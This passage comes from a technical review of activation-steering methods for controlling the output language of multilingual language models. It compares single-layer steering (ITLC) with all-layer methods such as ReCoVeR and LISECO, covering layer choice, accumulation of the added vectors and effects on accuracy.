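Raising the fixed strength by 50% corrected fewer answers and made the text less natural. In-Distribution Steering corrected the most answers, with only slightly higher perplexity than fixed steering. But the methods also differ in how often they intervene, so some of this advantage may come from steering at more positions. In Gemma 2 2B, a fixed strength of 1 averaged 0.08 over layers and tokens, which implies that fixed steering acted at only about one in twelve positions.

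MERA's results show that the safe strength depends on the task. In Gemma 2 2B, its average strength was 0.27 or 0.28 in all three tests. Perplexity stayed normal in two of them but reached 18.1 in the refusal test, where In-Distribution Steering had used an average strength of 0.12. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that coherence fell as a uniform strength increased in Qwen3.6-27B. Methods that shifted the states in a more controlled way did not raise cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the text is, as much.

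Vogels and colleagues did not test language, but their method would combine easily with ITLC. Because of how scikit-learn scales LDA coordinates, Euclidean distance from the target's mean is close to the distance they use. ITLC could compute that distance for each token and reduce α as the token approached the target language. The limit would have to be set from the states of single tokens rather than sentence averages.

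## One layer or all layers?

ITLC adds its vector at one layer, while ReCoVeR adds a vector at every layer. Comparing them at the same α would be unfair because vectors added to the residual stream accumulate across layers.

### How additions accumulate

Suppose a model has three layers and one number in the hidden state represents language. One method adds 1 to this number after layer 2 only, and another adds 1 after every layer. The table shows how far the number moves from its unsteered value after layers 1, 2 and 3. These shifts depend on how layers 2 and 3 react to a change in their input.

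| Reaction of the layers | Steering after layer 2 only | Steering after every layer | Ratio of final shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the shift | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Increase it by half | 0, 1, 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75 | 3.2 |
| Cancel half of it | 0, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 3.5 |

At the same α, the all-layer method ends with at least three times the shift of the one-layer method. Dividing the all-layer α by three would make the totals equal only if the shift didn't change what the layers add. Even then, the number would have moved by 0.33, 0.67 and 1 after the three layers, compared with 0, 1 and 1 in the one-layer method, so the layers would receive different inputs.

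Whether to steer at one layer or all layers depends on how later layers respond to a shift. If they pass it along, one addition is enough and further ones risk overshooting. If they cancel part of it, a single addition weakens before it reaches the output, while an all-layer method adds the shift again at each layer.

In a real model, the total also depends on how closely the vectors from different layers align. With α = 1, ReCoVeR's 28 additions in Qwen 2.5 would sum to a vector of length 28 if they all pointed the same way, or √28 (about 5.3) if they were all at right angles to each other.

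Class means from different layers also overlap, because the French mean after layer 3 already includes what French text contributed at layers 1 and 2. Suppose the gap between the English and French means is 2 after layer 1, 5 after layer 2 and 9 after layer 3. If the shift doesn't change what later layers add, adding the full gap each time moves an English state by a running total of 2, 7 and 16, so it ends far beyond the French mean at 9. Adding only the increase in the gap at each layer (2, 3 and 4) would bring the state to the French mean every time. If later layers instead processed the shifted state exactly like French text, the first addition of 2 would be enough. ReCoVeR scales its vectors to a fixed length, so it does not add the full gaps, but its vectors can still overlap in this way.

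A fair test therefore has to match the two methods on something other than α. One option is the relative size of the change, which Srivastav defines for a single layer as

ρ = |h' − h| / |h|

One could compare steering at one layer with steering at many by computing ρ from the final layer's states with and without steering. Both runs would have to process the same fixed text, because a steered model soon generates different text.

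Srivastav compared two directions in Qwen3.5-2B at matched ρ, because comparing them at equal α would have mixed up the quality of a direction with the length of its vector. The first was the language axis, the one of 150 principal components with the largest gap between the languages relative to its spread. The second came from Contrastive Activation Addition, a difference-in-means method. From English to Chinese, the language axis succeeded 24.5% of the time and the difference in means 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%.

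Two changes of equal size can still do different amounts of damage. To avoid this problem, one could raise α separately for each method until, say, 95% of answers are in the right language, and then compare how many are correct.

### Leaving out one layer at a time

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* tests which layers matter for steering Qwen 2.5. Sterz and colleagues used the benchmark's complex prompts in German, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese and Chinese. Steering every layer gave the highest line-level pass rate, 90.5%. They then left out one layer at a time. Omitting layer 1 or 2 lowered the pass rate most, and omitting one of layers 22 to 27 also lowered it more than omitting a middle layer. They connect this pattern to the hypothesis that the middle layers do the reasoning and rely on English-centred representations.

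This does not show that steering one middle layer would fail, because ReCoVeR was still steering the other 27. The notation of *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the difference clear. For a chosen set of layers S, steering adds

h'(l) = h(l) + α(l) v(l), for each layer l in S

Sterz and colleagues measured how much the share of answers in the right language drops when they steer all layers except one, compared with steering all layers. The case for ITLC depends on how that share changes when only one layer is steered, compared with no steering.

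These two measures can disagree completely. Suppose steering each of three layers with α = 1 adds 1 to the total shift, later layers pass the shift along unchanged, and the model switches language once the total reaches 2. Steering all three layers gives 3, and leaving out any one still gives 2, so no layer seems to matter. Yet steering any one layer alone is enough at α = 2, though not at α = 1.

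Something similar may explain why the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 seemed less important. When ReCoVeR skips layer 14, the state already includes 13 additions and receives another at layer 15, whereas skipping layer 1 leaves the state with no addition until layer 2.

ReCoVeR's scaling may also favour the early layers, because it adds a vector of the same length at every layer while hidden states tend to grow with depth. Repeating the test with vectors proportional to the length of the hidden state would show how much of the early layers' importance comes from the fixed length.

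### Steering one layer at a time

The most detailed single-layer evidence comes from Srivastav, who steered the full depth of six models and selected layers of a seventh. In these tests, α = 1 moves the average source state level with the average target state along the language axis. The best layers differed between language pairs even within one model, and between the two directions of the same pair:

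| Model | Switch | Where steering worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) | English → Chinese | Layers 17–23, with a dip near layer 12 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Chinese → English | A much broader range of layers |
| Qwen3.5-2B | English → Spanish | Layers 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Spanish → English | Layers 12–17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | English → Spanish | Early and middle layers |

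The middle layer, which ITLC uses, is not a safe default. In Qwen3.5-2B the middle layer is layer 12, which is a weak choice for steering from English to Chinese but a good one for steering from Spanish to English. This weakness does not appear in every model or with every method, since ITLC reached 100% for Chinese in Qwen2.5-0.5B when it steered both prompt and answer.

Srivastav also counted how often steering worked across all the layers and strengths tested. An output was a success if it scored at least 0.8 for the target language and had a repetition rate below 0.5.

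| Model | English → Chinese | Chinese → English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 11.1% | 46.4% |

The percentages depend on the range of strengths tested, which went up to 30 and so included many that were too high. The four larger models in the table all switched completely in both directions in at least one setting, so one layer can be enough, but that layer is hard to find, especially when steering away from English. ReCoVeR avoids that search, which is a practical advantage even if a well-chosen single layer works equally well.

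An all-layer method also steers the layers where strong steering does the most harm. Strong steering late in the network caused some form of failure in all 20 of Srivastav's full-depth tests, usually starting about three quarters of the way through the layers. The final layer was clearly the worst in 12 of them. ReCoVeR's additions at late layers may be small enough to avoid this, but the risk grows with α.

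In Qwen3.5-2B, removing the language component made little difference at early or middle layers, but at the final layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. By contrast, adding a vector at layer 18 was enough to turn the output almost entirely into English. This is another reason not to infer from ReCoVeR's leave-one-out test that the middle layers are unsuitable.

Single-layer steering can also preserve the ability to answer questions. Srivastav gave Qwen3.5-2B 200 ARC-Easy questions in English and steered it towards Chinese:

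| Condition | Correct | Valid answer format | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Much of the loss in accuracy under moderate steering came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although the questions that led to invalid answers may have been harder. ReCoVeR has no result on the same test, so these figures cannot show whether steering more layers would have done more damage.

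### Predicting the best layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a way to choose the layer without trying them all. For each of 21 languages, it computes the difference between that language's mean and the combined mean of the others. It then computes the correlations between these language vectors and takes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix:

f = largest eigenvalue / sum of all eigenvalues

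A high f means one direction accounts for most of the structure in the vectors. The paper calls f multilinguality and 1 − f separability, and recommends steering where the two are equal, at f = 0.5. The idea is that steering needs both structure that languages share and differences that distinguish them.

However, f is an imperfect measure of shared structure. Each vector compares one language with all the others, so a weighted sum of the 21 vectors is always zero, and they cannot all point the same way. If f is 1, they lie along a single line, with some languages on each side. A high value could therefore mean that the model mainly separates the languages into two groups, such as by script, rather than representing them all alike.

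The rule selected a region around layers 13–15 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma 2 9B. To test it, the researchers gave each model an English sentence to translate, with the instructions in one language, and steered the output towards another. They computed the steering vector w from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Because they also added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the method reduces to adding a fixed vector at one layer:

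h' = h + αW_dec w

These are the results at five layers of each model, using autoencoders trained on all 21 languages. COMET uses another language model to score translation quality.

| Model | Layer | Right language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 54.2% | 39.8 |
| | 13 | 58.2% | 66.3 |
| | 15 | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| | 19 | 24.1% | 68.7 |
| | 25 | 0.1% | 11.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 0.0% | 4.1 |
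| | 14 | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| | 23 | 24.3% | 58.2 |
| | 32 | 17.1% | 47.4 |
| | 40 | 0.0% | 9.3 |

In Llama, steering at layers 6 and 15 switched the language about equally often, but translations were much better at layer 15. This supports Lopo and colleagues' argument that steering near the middle preserves more meaning. In Gemma, the rule selected both layers 14 and 23. Steering at layer 14 worked well, but steering at layer 23 produced the right language less than half as often.

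The poor results at later layers may be partly due to the steering strength. The researchers used the same strength α at every layer (5 in Llama and 100 in Gemma), although DiffMean in *CLaS-Bench* needed more strength at later layers. Their results also depend on the autoencoder. With Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for Gemma, steering at layer 6 produced the right language more often than steering at layer 14 (74.4% versus 45.0%), but with a lower COMET score (49.6 versus 61.8).

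*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) chooses a layer by measuring how often the logit lens already predicts the correct next word at each one. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the lens gave no correct predictions for factual and word-completion prompts in layers 0–15. Trying to steer the answer from London to Paris had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22.

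Across 24 pairs of concepts, the highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But these tests used single-word answers. A language vector can work at an earlier layer, before the answer is readable, because later layers can still put the answer into the new language.

### The best depth depends on the goal

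Switching a model to another language means overriding the language of the prompt, whereas fixing language confusion usually means reinforcing a language the prompt already requests. In Srivastav's test with Qwen3.5-2B, a request for Chinese worked 83% of the time, steering alone 90%, and both together 95%. Weaker steering may be enough to correct the remaining errors, and it may work best at different layers.

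*Multilingual Steering by Design* found such a difference. When the prompt was already in the target language, Llama's gains in translation quality rose steadily towards the last layers instead of peaking near the middle. In Gemma, early layers worked better for this purpose. Using one layer for both purposes would therefore be a compromise in either model.

Steering can also aim to improve accuracy, without necessarily changing the output language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* gives the model worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. It shifts the model's states towards the question's language, often only in the worked examples. For maths problems, the reasoning in the examples stays in English.

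For Llama 3.1 8B, Kirtane and Huang tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 and chose the best one for each language on a validation set. They chose layer 10 for 11 of 14 languages on XNLI, the sentence-inference test. Layer 5 was the most common choice for both sets of maths problems. These layers may help the model connect the examples with the question, which is different from choosing the words of an answer.

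Some of the 4.9-point gain on MGSM, one of the maths sets, also comes from the search, because random vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way, raised accuracy by 1.4 points. With 84 test questions per language, a single question changes the score by 1.2 points, so the preference for early layers is more convincing as a pattern across many languages than as a recommendation for any one. Kirtane and Huang leave a systematic comparison with multi-layer steering to future work.

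*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) studies whether a model gives consistent facts in different languages. It tested each of the 48 layers of Gemma 3 12B at 15 strengths, or 720 settings for each language and version of the vector. Only a few narrow regions gave strong gains, and some settings made results worse. The measured effects are uncertain because each language had an average of only 8 usable test subjects for one version of the vector and about 25 for the other two.

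### Comparing ITLC with an all-layer method

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare ITLC directly with ReCoVeR or another all-layer method. The closest study is *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which compares single-layer DiffMean with LISECO (Linear Semantic Control), a method that can steer many layers. The comparison covers eight models and language pairs drawn from English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese.

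LISECO trains a linear probe at each layer to recognise the target language. If w holds the probe's weights and c is the score that a state must reach, the method makes the smallest change that reaches it:

- h' = h + ((c − w · h) / |w|²) w, if w · h is below c
- h' = h, otherwise

This rule limits how much the shifts accumulate across layers. Suppose the required score is 2, w has length 1 and a state's score starts at 0. LISECO adds 2 at the first layer. If the next layer preserves that shift, LISECO adds nothing there. If the next layer cancels 0.5 of it, LISECO adds 0.5. ReCoVeR would add a vector of the same length each time.

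Michaelov and colleagues counted an output as successful only if it was in the target language, closer in meaning to the correct ending of a short story than to a wrong one, and not much less probable than ordinary output in that language. They measured probability with a model of short word sequences, which is less likely than a neural model to give repetitive text a high probability. LISECO did at least as well as DiffMean in most of the eight models and needed much less tuning.

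LISECO differs from DiffMean in its direction, how it sets the strength, and the number of layers it steers. Probe directions did worse than DiffMean in Llama on *CLaS-Bench*, where the strength was fixed, so LISECO's success may be due more to its adaptive strength than to its direction. That success does not show that adding fixed vectors at every layer would work as well.

A direct test would vary the direction and the number of layers separately:

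| Direction | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | Single-layer DiffMean | ReCoVeR |
| LDA-projected difference | ITLC | ITLC with a separate LDA fit for each layer |

All four versions should use the same model and FLORES-200 sentences, steer the same tokens, and treat the length of the steered state the same way. Qwen 2.5 would be a natural choice because ITLC reports settings for the 0.5-billion-parameter version and ReCoVeR for the 7-billion one. Qwen3.5-2B would be a useful addition because Srivastav has already mapped where single-layer steering works in it.

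Single-layer methods require choosing a layer and a strength, while all-layer methods require only a strength. To compare them fairly, researchers should try the same number of settings for each, using validation prompts that are not in the final test. Graders should judge correctness regardless of the answer's language, so that better language control does not hide a loss of meaning. Plotting correctness against the share of answers in the right language would show which method loses less correctness at the same level of language control.

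The prompts should cover three cases separately: a request for another language, no mention of the output language, and a question already in the target language. The better method could differ between cases.

If an all-layer method wins, two further versions would show why. Steering only layers 1, 2 and 22–27 of the larger Qwen 2.5 would show whether the layers that mattered most in the leave-one-out test are enough. Adding at each layer only the part of the gap that earlier additions have not closed would show whether ReCoVeR benefits from steering again at each layer or just from a larger total shift.
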